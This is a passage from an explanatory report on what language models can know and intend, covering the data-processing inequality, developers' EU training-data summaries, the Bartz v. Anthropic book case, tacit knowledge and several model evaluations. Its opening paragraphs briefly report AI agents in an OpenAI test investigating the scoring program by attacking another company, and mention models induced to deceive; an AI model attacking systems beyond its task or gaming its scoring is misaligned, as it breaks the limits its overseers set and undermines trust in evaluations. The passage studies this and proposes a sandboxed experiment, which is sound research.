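The rhyme experiment is the best answer to this doubt, because changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it. A habit of ending lines with "rabbit" wouldn't explain why the model wrote a new line leading up to "green". The "bread" experiment is a partial answer, since the model's verdict depended on an earlier state, but it is unclear whether that state was an intention. Consistent preferences don't answer it, because a model could rank outcomes consistently out of habit, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the rankings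 motivated anything else. Testing the Hugging Face agents would require changing what they knew about the scoring and seeing whether their behaviour changed to match.

Sceptics can also say that the goals come from the prompt or from the role a model is playing. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a fictional scenario that encourages it. It is then unclear whether a model is trying to create a false belief or following an instruction to act like a character who would. None of the studies in this section fully answers this objection. The models wrote rhymes because someone asked for a poem, researchers tell the models to build the towers in tests like Everitt's, and the introspective reports were most reliable when the models were playing the assistant.

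But a goal that comes from somebody else is still a goal, as when a clerk books a flight for her boss. The objection therefore counts much more against the claim that models have lasting goals of their own than against the claim that they can pursue a goal. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, though people still determine its objectives through how they design and use it. This description fits most of the evidence well, but it fits the Hugging Face agents less well. OpenAI came up with the test, but there is no indication that anyone asked the agents to investigate the scoring program by attacking another company.

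To help find out where that aim came from, researchers could run the same model in a safely isolated copy of the test, give some agents the usual instructions and others a different role or a task with no score, and count how many in each group investigate the scoring. If only agents with the original instructions did so, the aim probably came from the prompt. If agents did so across roles and tasks, even when it earned them nothing, that would be much better evidence that the model acquired the goal in training.

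## Finding out what a model could have learned from its training data

A model's weights change only during training, so any goal or fact they hold, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, must come from the training data. The claim that models know only the public record is right to the extent that a model can't have learned a fact that nothing in its training data bears on. Whether that data goes beyond the public record depends on what developers put into it, which they keep partly secret.

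### A limit on what the weights can hold

Let X be a fact about the world, C the training data and M the trained model. People who know something about X write texts, take pictures and rate answers, and some of this ends up in C. Training then turns C into M. If X can affect M only by way of C, then

I(X;M) ≤ I(X;C).

Here I(X;M) is the mutual information between X and M, which is the number of bits by which a perfect examination of the model would reduce someone's uncertainty about X. The theorem, called the data-processing inequality, means that the model can't carry more information about X than the data did. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) sets up training in the same way, with facts shaping the data and the data shaping the weights. The random starting weights don't raise this limit, because they are independent of X. But C has to include everything that training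 uses, including raters' judgments, since a rater who knows X can convey it just by preferring true answers.

Suppose a committee met in 1974 on one of the eight floors of an office building, with each floor equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If nothing in the training data bears on which floor it was, I(X;C) is zero, and a model of any size will name the right floor 1 time in 8. Suppose instead that the data includes a memoir in which a member recalls going upstairs to the meeting from the fourth-floor canteen. This rules out the lower four floors, which provides one bit of information, and the best possible guess is right 1 time in 4.

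One bit can be worth more than that. Suppose the data contained a rumour instead, from someone who names the right floor 63% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. The rumour is also worth one bit, but a model that repeated it would be right 63% of the time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the data-processing inequality limits information, not recall, and that getting from one to the other takes a second theorem, Fano's inequality:

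H(X|M) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(n − 1).

H(X|M) is the uncertainty about X that remains given the model, p is the chance of a wrong answer, h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong, and n is the number of possible values. If there are eight floors and 2 bits of uncertainty remain, p must be at least 0.37, so no model could do better than the rumour.

### What follows from the limit

Training data can settle a fact that no sentence in it states. Suppose that, besides the memoir, the data includes a letter with a complaint about the slow lift to the meeting, and a brochure showing that the lift stopped only at even-numbered floors. That leaves the sixth and eighth floors. Another letter mentions the meeting room's blue carpet, and a decorator's invoice lists blue carpet for floors 3, 4, 7 and 8. So the committee met on the eighth floor, although nobody wrote that down. "What people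 have documented" can mean what documents state or what they jointly imply, and the inequality limits a model only to what they jointly imply.

It also places no limit on conclusions that need no further information. For example, a model could work out that the 1,000th prime number is 7,919 even if the number appeared nowhere in its training data, because this follows from the definition of a prime. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Computation can't create information about something outside the system, but it can make more of the available information usable by a procedure with limited resources. Only experiments can show how much models actually work out this way.

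Making a model bigger doesn't recover information that was missing from its training data. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to descriptions of numerical records. If a model has learned only that a shop's sales rose steadily in spring, it can't reliably give the figure for 14 April. This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, the size of the training corpus or the amount of post-training. The paper is correct about this, but the limit applies only when a model has the description without the record. The paper itself raises the objection that someone can put the record into the model's context.

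What a speaker means can also depend on things her words leave out. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab". They divide the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning into two parts:

H(meaning | words) = H(meaning | words, context) + I(meaning; context | words).

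The first part remains even for a listener who shares the speaker's situation, and is usually small. Knowing the situation would clear up the second part, but no representation of the words alone can recover it, however much text a model has trained on. The paper supports this with experiments on artificial languages, Mandarin sentences that leave out pronouns, and references to colours.

The result may sound more damaging to language models than it is. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a model that reads a whole transcript has that part. If the next line of a story describes the builder's assistant carrying over a slab, the text shows what "Slab!" meant. But *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that the same inequality applies when a prompt leaves out something the right answer depends on, and no model can make up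 for the omission.

### What developers say they train on

For most facts, people outside a company can't work out I(X;C) because they don't know what C contains. Some of the best public evidence comes from the summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site.

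The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemini 3 Pro. The amount of training text listed for Gemini comes from Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
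|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion | Photographs, diagrams and illustrations |
| Audio and video | Over 1 million hours of each | None | Both, including speech and performances |
| Private datasets | From partners, in many fields | Licensed and unlicensed | On education, science and mathematics |
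| Users' data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions | Chats with Gemini Apps |
| Output of other models | From GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and others | From several kinds of model, some unreleased | From the Gemini 3 family and others |
| Other sources | Work by paid professionals | "Acquired physical texts" | Google's business operations and workforce |
| Latest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 | January 2025 |

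Much of the training data is public text. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, and Anthropic also uses datasets from GitHub, where programmers share code. But users' conversations aren't public. A nurse who asks a chatbot to help her explain how her ward really hands over patients at night may tell it something nobody has published.

Companies limit their use of such conversations. OpenAI's use depends on privacy settings and opt-outs, and the company filters its data to reduce personal information. Anthropic says it trains on chats that users report as feedback or otherwise allow it to use, and possibly on its employees' use of unreleased models. The privacy policy that ConductAtlas quotes lets Anthropic train on conversations unless the user opts out, so "allow" can mean not having objected. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much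 of what the nurse wrote would end up in the training data.

Developers also pay people to write training data. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records Anthropic's use of paid contractors. An accountant who writes out how she would check a suspicious invoice adds to the training data, even if no one has published the method.

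Training data can also include video. GPT-6 Astra's includes over a million hours of it, though OpenAI says it uses such material through captions, transcripts and similar text. Text like this from cookery videos would convey what the cooks said but much less about how they held the knife. Training on tasks whose results are checked adds a different kind of information. A test that passes or fails a program provides at most one bit, but the program may be one that no person has ever written about.

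Some training data is text generated by other models. By the data-processing inequality, an older model's output can't contain more information about the outside world than the model, its prompts and any later filtering supplied. But OpenAI also uses text from other companies' models, which may have learned from data that OpenAI never had. Generated text can also make sparsely covered material easier to learn, for example by restating a rarely mentioned fact in twenty different ways. OpenAI uses it where specialised data is scarce.

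### The books in Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic's phrase "acquired physical texts" is vague, but a lawsuit revealed how it had acquired books for earlier models. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, at least five million of them from a site called Library Genesis. From 2024 it bought millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

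The figure of seven million doesn't show how many books Claude has read, because it counts copies. Alsup noted that Anthropic had five copies of one of Bartz's novels. Anthropic's engineers also chose only parts of the collection for training, trying different selections and comparing the results. The company had produced a spreadsheet showing what went into its various mixes, but took it back in April 2025, and it resisted putting on record which copies it had used. To decide Anthropic's motion, Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorised works almost word for word. That assumption isn't a finding about how much Claude remembers.

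Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026 and that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, so more details may come out.

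Most of these books were public in that anyone could have bought or borrowed them, but they show that "everything online" is too narrow a description of the training data. They also taught the models more than facts. Alsup wrote that Anthropic valued such books above all for their good writing, and that it could have trained without any books if it had spent more on things like staff writers.

### What remains undisclosed

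On its form, the EU asks developers to list the websites that supplied the most training data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI listed categories such as "legal and government resources". Anthropic listed kinds of site and said that some addresses end in .com, .org or .net.

This vagueness is typical. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed the available summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled or mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Most of those using Common Crawl hadn't identified which version they used. This omission matters for judging what a model could know, because each version is public and a researcher who knew which one a company had used could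 search it for any mention of our committee.

The size bands are also so coarse that "more than 10 trillion" covers both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion. None of the three developers in the table gives the proportions of its sources, so the same summary could describe a corpus that is nearly all web pages or one that is half books and private datasets.

Disclosure has improved. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for publishing no meaningful summaries for their new models. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since found 80 summaries, but none for another 46 models that the lab thinks need one. The lab grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's C and D+. The only summary with an A+ for both comes from Pleias, a much smaller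 developer. The grades depend on the lab's scoring method, but the contrast suggests that large companies could disclose more.

### Languages with few web pages

The web contains much more text in some languages than in others, even after allowing for how many people speak them. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* analysed a Common Crawl archive from 2026 and found 122 languages that each accounted for less than 0.1% of its pages. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because Keenable's table gives no speaker count for most of these languages.

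Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely with the method, including whether it counts websites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, which studies languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of web pages and Chinese for 19%. Neither source measures the share of English in a particular company's training data.

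A language with a small share of the training data can still have a lot of text. According to Common Crawl, one of its archives from early 2025 contains about 2.7 billion pages, so a language with 0.1% of them would have about 2.7 million. Developers can also give such languages more weight, and Anthropic says it deliberately includes Basque and Breton. A model can also use what it learned in one language to answer in another. But if people have recorded a fact only in a language with a few thousand pages, a model can learn it only from those pages, and facts that people pass on only in speech may be missing from the data.

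### Rare facts

A model can also fail to learn a fact that is in its training data. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Language models answered correctly more often when there were more of these documents.

Those models are old, but newer models' knowledge is still uneven. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a typical model's knowledge as thin on "anything rare, recent, or niche". Anthropic (2026) also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on factual questions in 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. It gave more correct answers than Sonnet 5 had, but also slightly more wrong ones, which can happen when a model declines to answer less often.

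Part of the explanation is that a model has limited storage capacity. A model with N weights of b bits each can store at most bN bits about its training data, as *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) notes. For a trillion 16-bit weights, that is 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* puts the capacity for arbitrary facts orders of magnitude below the number of weights, partly because structured knowledge takes up much of the space.

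*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats training as lossy compression, in which an ideally compressed model keeps only the information that helps it predict. Storing the capital of France improves a model's predictions in many passages. Training does little to make the model store the floor on which a committee met in 1974, because that detail improves predictions in only one or two.

A model's failure to recall a fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from its training data, and isn't conclusive evidence that it is missing from the weights. *In-Cell Learning* counts a fact as recalled only if the model's most likely output matches the answer exactly, and acknowledges that this overlooks information the model holds but can't produce. For example, a model that never names the eighth floor unprompted might still pick it from a list of eight options more often than by chance.

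### Recent events

Gemini 3 Pro was released in November 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Without a search tool or documents in its context, it had no information about the ten months before its release. The gap appears much shorter for some later models. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, and Anthropic's data for Claude Opus 5 runs into the month the model was released.

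But those dates are for the latest data of any kind. OpenAI's own web crawling for Astra ended in about May, so any data it collected in August came from other sources and may have included little about August. The AI Accountability Lab has a related objection to the wording "some data", which it says gives only the impression of information. A model also tends to know less about the period just before its cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A model whose data ends a week after an election has only the first reports of it.

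### How much public text there is

Common Crawl's 2.7 billion pages from early 2025 would contain about 2.7 trillion tokens if pages averaged 1,000 tokens each, a figure assumed here for convenience. This is one of many archives, and they overlap. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that all public text written by people came to about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

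"More than 10 trillion tokens" could therefore be a few per cent of the public record or a large part of it. Skycak writes that language models "basically just read everything online", which is probably an exaggeration. OpenAI and Anthropic say that their crawlers do not go past paywalls or passwords and that they follow websites' crawling instructions, in Anthropic's case at least where it considers this appropriate. Both companies then remove duplicates and filter the rest.

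The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model could learn. A thousand copies of the same news report contain hardly more information about the event than one copy, though repetition may help the model memorize it.

### How much of the claim is literally true

Anthropic claims that a model "only knows what was in its training data". This is true of the knowledge stored in the model's weights, if "in" covers what the data implies as well as what it states, and if we set aside conclusions that need no data. The claim is false for a model with documents or search results in its context.

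Skycak's claim that models learn from what people have written down publicly is false as a description of current training data, which also includes private conversations and archives, work that experts were paid to produce, pictures, and machine-generated text. His claim may still be a fair approximation if most of what these models know comes from publicly available text, but developers haven't published the proportions needed to check.

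## Finding out what the training data leaves out

Suppose a bakery's oven runs hot on the left, and everyone who works there knows to turn the trays halfway through. Nobody has written this down, though it would take one sentence. The head baker can tell by touch when dough is ready but can't describe the feeling well enough for a beginner to use. The staff have all been there long enough to have learned which customer's complaints are jokes. The rye loaf recipe is in a locked file on the owner's computer.

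A language model trained on public text would lack all of this, but for different reasons that call for different remedies. Someone could write down the fact about the oven, and the owner could share the recipe. Capturing the feel of the dough might take touch sensors and many recorded attempts. The remedy for the jokes is the least clear, because they change as the staff and customers change.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

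In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued that know-how can't consist entirely of knowing rules. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, choosing and applying that rule would also take intelligence, which would require another rule, and so on. His argument suggests that someone could read every baking manual and still be unable to bake. It doesn't show that a machine can't have know-how, since a network doesn't consult its weights as a rulebook.

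The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the problem in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, recall his example of picking out a familiar face from a million others without being able to say how. Polanyi added that a witness can still convey a face to the police by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a set of drawings. So people can sometimes convey what they can't describe, given the right means. But asking them to pay attention to a skill can disrupt it, like the pianist in Polanyi's example who falters when he thinks about his fingers.

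The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. One of these, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could state but haven't, often because they don't realise that anyone else needs it. Collins and Thorne give the example of an early type of gas laser. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its wire too long for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a successful group could copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the wire short, without knowing why this helped. The explanation was written down and became widely known only later.

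Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Collins thinks the physics of cycling can be written down in full, but people can't calculate fast enough to use it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues instead that the best value of each variable in a skill depends continuously on all the others, and that no set of discrete rules could capture this. But physicists routinely write down equations for quantities that depend continuously on one another, so Collins's explanation seems better.

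Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which is the same movement each time, with a greeting, which has to suit the occasion. The same gesture can seem friendly in one place and hostile or mad in another. A list of good greetings would slowly go out of date, and its users would need to know when each one applied.

In the bakery, the fact about the oven is relational tacit knowledge, the feel of the dough is somatic, and the jokes are collective. The recipe isn't tacit, because the owner has written it down.

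### How physicists decide what not to read

Collins spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves. He once sent a small group of them a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one of the group said it was professionally done. The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and didn't study it further.

Collins drew eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and hadn't come across similar work by him. The author had few scientific accomplishments. The journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle of people. The argument was a typical attack on relativity, and the physicists considered such attacks a dead cause. Unspoken aspects of the style also played a part. Finally, Collins thought their training had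 directed their attention elsewhere from the start.

Several of these reasons leave written traces. A model with a search tool could look up the author's publications and count how often the journal's contributors cite one another. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but they object that a purely statistical filter would also exclude every radical idea when it first appears. Physicists do consider some strange claims. They listened when Joe Weber said that his own kind of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than people believed, because he had earned their respect.

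Respect also shows up in print, so it isn't obvious that a model would treat Weber's claim and the fringe paper alike. Collins and Thorne didn't test this. They argue from how models acquire information. They did ask a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered no, which shows that models can reproduce a settled consensus that many people have written about at length. The physicists were judging a paper that their colleagues had mostly ignored, so a model would have much less text to learn from. A better test would give models and physicists the same unfamiliar papers, some from the fringe and some that are odd but sound, and compare their choices.

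Some of what the physicists tell one another is in emails and text messages, which Collins and Thorne count as a continuation of conversation when the people know each other. These messages are private, but a developer could train on them if the physicists agreed. Collins and Thorne doubt that this would be enough, because physicists learn in a certain order, with general training in physics before they join a specialist group. Collins thinks he still lacks something, despite his 45 years, because he never had that training.

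### A chatbot supplied with fringe papers

In a related experiment, reported in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up two customised versions of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. One answered questions about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number in atomic physics that nobody can yet derive from theory. They gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, a website for unorthodox science, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to the site.

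Experts then marked the answers out of ten for correctness. Ordinary ChatGPT generally scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions between 0 and 2. The customised version answered yes when asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, but the expert's answer was that we don't know yet.

This is weaker evidence about judgment than the marks suggest, because the researchers had told the chatbots to accept the papers. A physicist who agreed to answer only from those ten papers would also give some very odd answers. The experiment does show that someone can produce a fluent source of bad physics with little work, since choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic and required no retraining. The high marks for ordinary ChatGPT also suggest that public text conveys mainstream physics fairly well.

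Two of Collins and colleagues' preliminary tests provide more evidence about expert knowledge. In one, they asked a set of models to write a physics journal article about the supposed detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that such a heavy black hole would produce a frequency too low for the detector to pick up. In the other test, the researchers asked about detecting an unusual kind of wave. Some models made suggestions that involved turning the detectors, which no one familiar with the experiment would suggest because the detectors are enormous and can't be turned.

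The mass limit of neutron stars is in textbooks, so it was very probably in the models' training data. They may have failed to apply it, or they may have just done what the prompt asked and written the paper. Asking them directly how heavy a neutron star can be would help show whether they lacked the knowledge or didn't use it.

### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

The same problem affects Collins and Thorne's best-known test. In the ordinary Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant tries to win a car hidden in one of three boxes. The other two contain goats. After she picks a box, the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the others to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She should switch, because her first choice has a 1/3 chance of being right and the remaining box has a 2/3 chance.

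In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the boxes had glass doors. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models reason better. But Collins also tried a version with ordinary doors, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that they find this puzzling. Their explanation doesn't easily account for it, since there can't have been much online discussion of that version.

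Collins and Thorne then wrote a new version of the puzzle, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, and all of them recommended switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse only to say that the mathematics was the same. Of the 14 people who answered, Collins and Thorne excluded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they focused on disputing the original puzzle. The other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol, and one wanted to switch to the open box, where the goat was visible.

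The difference between 20 out of 20 and 10 out of 10 is far too large to be due to chance, and the exclusions don't explain it. But the people weren't better at every part of the puzzle, since two of the ten thought the chances were now 50:50. The question also didn't say what the contestant wanted, and the models' answer was correct if she still wanted the car.

More importantly, the written record covers the value of goats, so a gap there can't explain why the models failed. There are plenty of novels about life after the collapse of civilisation, and plenty of books about keeping goats. The failure better fits what Collins and Thorne call "overshadowing", in which a familiar answer is so common in the training data that it drowns out a new detail. In an example they quote, someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely it was to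 be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment about a living cat.

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it. Their paper came out in the journal *Synthese* in April 2026, so a model that answers correctly now might have learned to consider what the contestant wants, or it might have been trained on the paper. Researchers could find out which only by testing the model on a new puzzle.

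### What the senses contribute

Someone who has never tasted a lime can learn from books that limes are sour and green. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that people acquire concepts through their senses and movements, and also from language alone. Nearly everyone has both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Language models help because some have learned only from text.

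Ciaccio and Rinaldi were commenting on a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who compared models' ratings of thousands of words with people's. Some scales, such as pleasantness, had little to do with the body. Others measured how much we experience what a word refers to through a particular sense, or by moving a particular part of the body. The models' ratings were most like people's on the first kind of scale, less so on the sensory scales, and least on the movement scales. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision.

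One would expect this pattern if people write a lot about whether things are pleasant and much less about which muscles they use. The gap also seems to depend on the type of data, since pictures helped with visual features but probably wouldn't help much with the feel of dough.

The study measures how closely a model's ratings match people's, which is narrower than sensory knowledge. A model could match them exactly without ever having tasted anything, just as a person without a sense of smell could learn which things other people describe as smelly. A model could also give bad ratings because it misunderstood the scale. So the results show which facts about human experience are harder to recover from text, but not whether a model knows what a lime tastes like. That depends on whether such knowledge requires experience, as some accounts of understanding hold.

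### Beginners in a laboratory

If hands-on skill can't be put into words, a model that communicates mainly in words shouldn't be much help in teaching it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants attempted a series of biology tasks over eight weeks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI, and the rest to use both the internet and the leading language models of the time.

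Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were much lower, which left far too few successes to detect a moderate effect.

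Other results were more favourable to the models. People with access to them got at least slightly further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the plausible range included the possibility of no benefit.

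Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as keeping a sample sterile, or seeing whether cells are healthy, better by watching someone than by reading. This fits the idea of somatic tacit knowledge. But over half of the people with only the internet managed the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. People can evidently learn more hands-on skill from the public record, including video, than experts had assumed.

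In another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Knowing which materials to use has little to do with touch. It is ordinary factual knowledge that people write down, so missing tacit knowledge can't account for all of the models' limited benefit.

The trial is also only indirect evidence of what models know. It measured how much beginners got from the models, and a beginner might not ask the right question or recognise a bad answer. For example, 40% of the participants with access to a model never uploaded a photograph of their work. And the models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how much the far stronger models released since would help.

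### Knowledge that people pass on in speech

In 1907 a tsunami killed many people on Simeulue, an island off Sumatra. The survivors' families passed on the story, a local word for such a wave (*smong*), and a rule to run to the hills if the ground shakes hard and the sea draws back. When the tsunami of December 2004 struck, people on Simeulue ran to the hills. Brian McAdoo and colleagues reported in 2006 that only seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died.

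The rule is easy to state in one sentence, but the islanders had passed it on by talking, in languages that hardly appear on the web. A model trained on the public text of 2003 would probably have had little or nothing about *smong*. Its training data might well have included the general rule, since scientists elsewhere had written about the sea drawing back before a tsunami, but would have been less likely to show that tens of thousands of people on this island would act on the warning at once.

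Researchers have now written about *smong* many times, so it is no longer missing. The same is true of any unwritten knowledge an author cites, because citing it puts it in writing. Published examples therefore tend to make unwritten knowledge look easier to capture than it may be.

By a rough calculation, people say as much in three days as they have ever published. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people speaks 10,000 words a day. This is less than the 16,000 or so that Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated for university students in 2007, because the world average has to include babies. The total is 80 trillion words a day, or about 107 trillion tokens at four tokens to three words. The stock of public text is perhaps 300 trillion tokens.

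The volume of unrecorded talk doesn't show that the training data leaves out nearly all human knowledge, because most talk repeats what is already widely known or concerns matters nobody will need to know about next week, such as who is picking up the children. A recording would also miss much of what the speakers knew, including whatever they could see and didn't need to mention. Nobody has measured what fraction of talk contains something worth knowing that hasn't been written down, but even a tiny fraction would add up. If it were one word in a million, that would be 80 million words a day, enough for 800 long books.

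One remedy is to ask people. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that interviews a company's staff about an undocumented data table. It asks what the columns mean, criticises its own description, and moves on to colleagues whom people mention. In 94.9% of 864 simulations, it recovered all the information about the table, sometimes without interviewing the one person who had known it all at the start.

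But the staff were language models too, and the researchers had given them facts that they could state when asked. Real employees forget things, don't have time, or don't realise that what they know is unusual. The method suits facts like the bakery's hot oven, but an interview about the feel of the dough would run into Polanyi's problem.

### Tacit knowledge inside a model

Budding argues that models can have tacit knowledge themselves, meaning unstated rules that produce many separate performances. She illustrates Martin Davies's conditions for this with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". First, its inputs and outputs have to be about something. Second, a single internal mechanism has to produce all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, whatever the wording. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would not meet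 this condition. Third, sentences about the tower have to share some property that triggers this mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition, because a network's activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns of activity need only be similar enough for the network to process them in the same way. Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. Its answers to reworded questions also changed, which suggests a shared mechanism produced them. Budding calls this evidence preliminary and leaves open whether the result counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

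Even if she is right, her argument doesn't fill any gap in the training data. The location of the Eiffel Tower is widely known, and it counts as tacit here only because of how the model stores it. Her argument does undermine the idea that a model can hold only what someone could write out as explicit rules. Cheng makes a related point about the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on rules that programmers collected by interviewing specialists. Those systems disappointed partly because the specialists couldn't state much of what they knew. A network can learn a rule that nobody has stated, provided its training data contains enough of the rule's effects.

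### Explaining experts from what they do

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recover expert knowledge from its effects. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

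People who had never tutored mathematics then read one of the guides, or none, and wrote replies to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies out of ten for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, the novices scored about 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with the guide based on interviews, and there was no gap with the guide that GPT-4o had extracted from the conversations.

The study's title overstates this result. Nearly all of the advantage GPT-4o's guide had over the interview-based one was in caring, and the difference in usefulness could easily have been chance. The first step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the child's effort, and replies that open with "Good try" are likely to score well for caring. In a separate test, where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college's website did about as well overall as its guide, though they produced less useful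 replies. The scoring is also a concern, because GPT-4o both extracted the guide and marked the results. Cho and colleagues checked its marks against those of eight experienced tutors, who agreed with it fairly well about caring and less well about usefulness.

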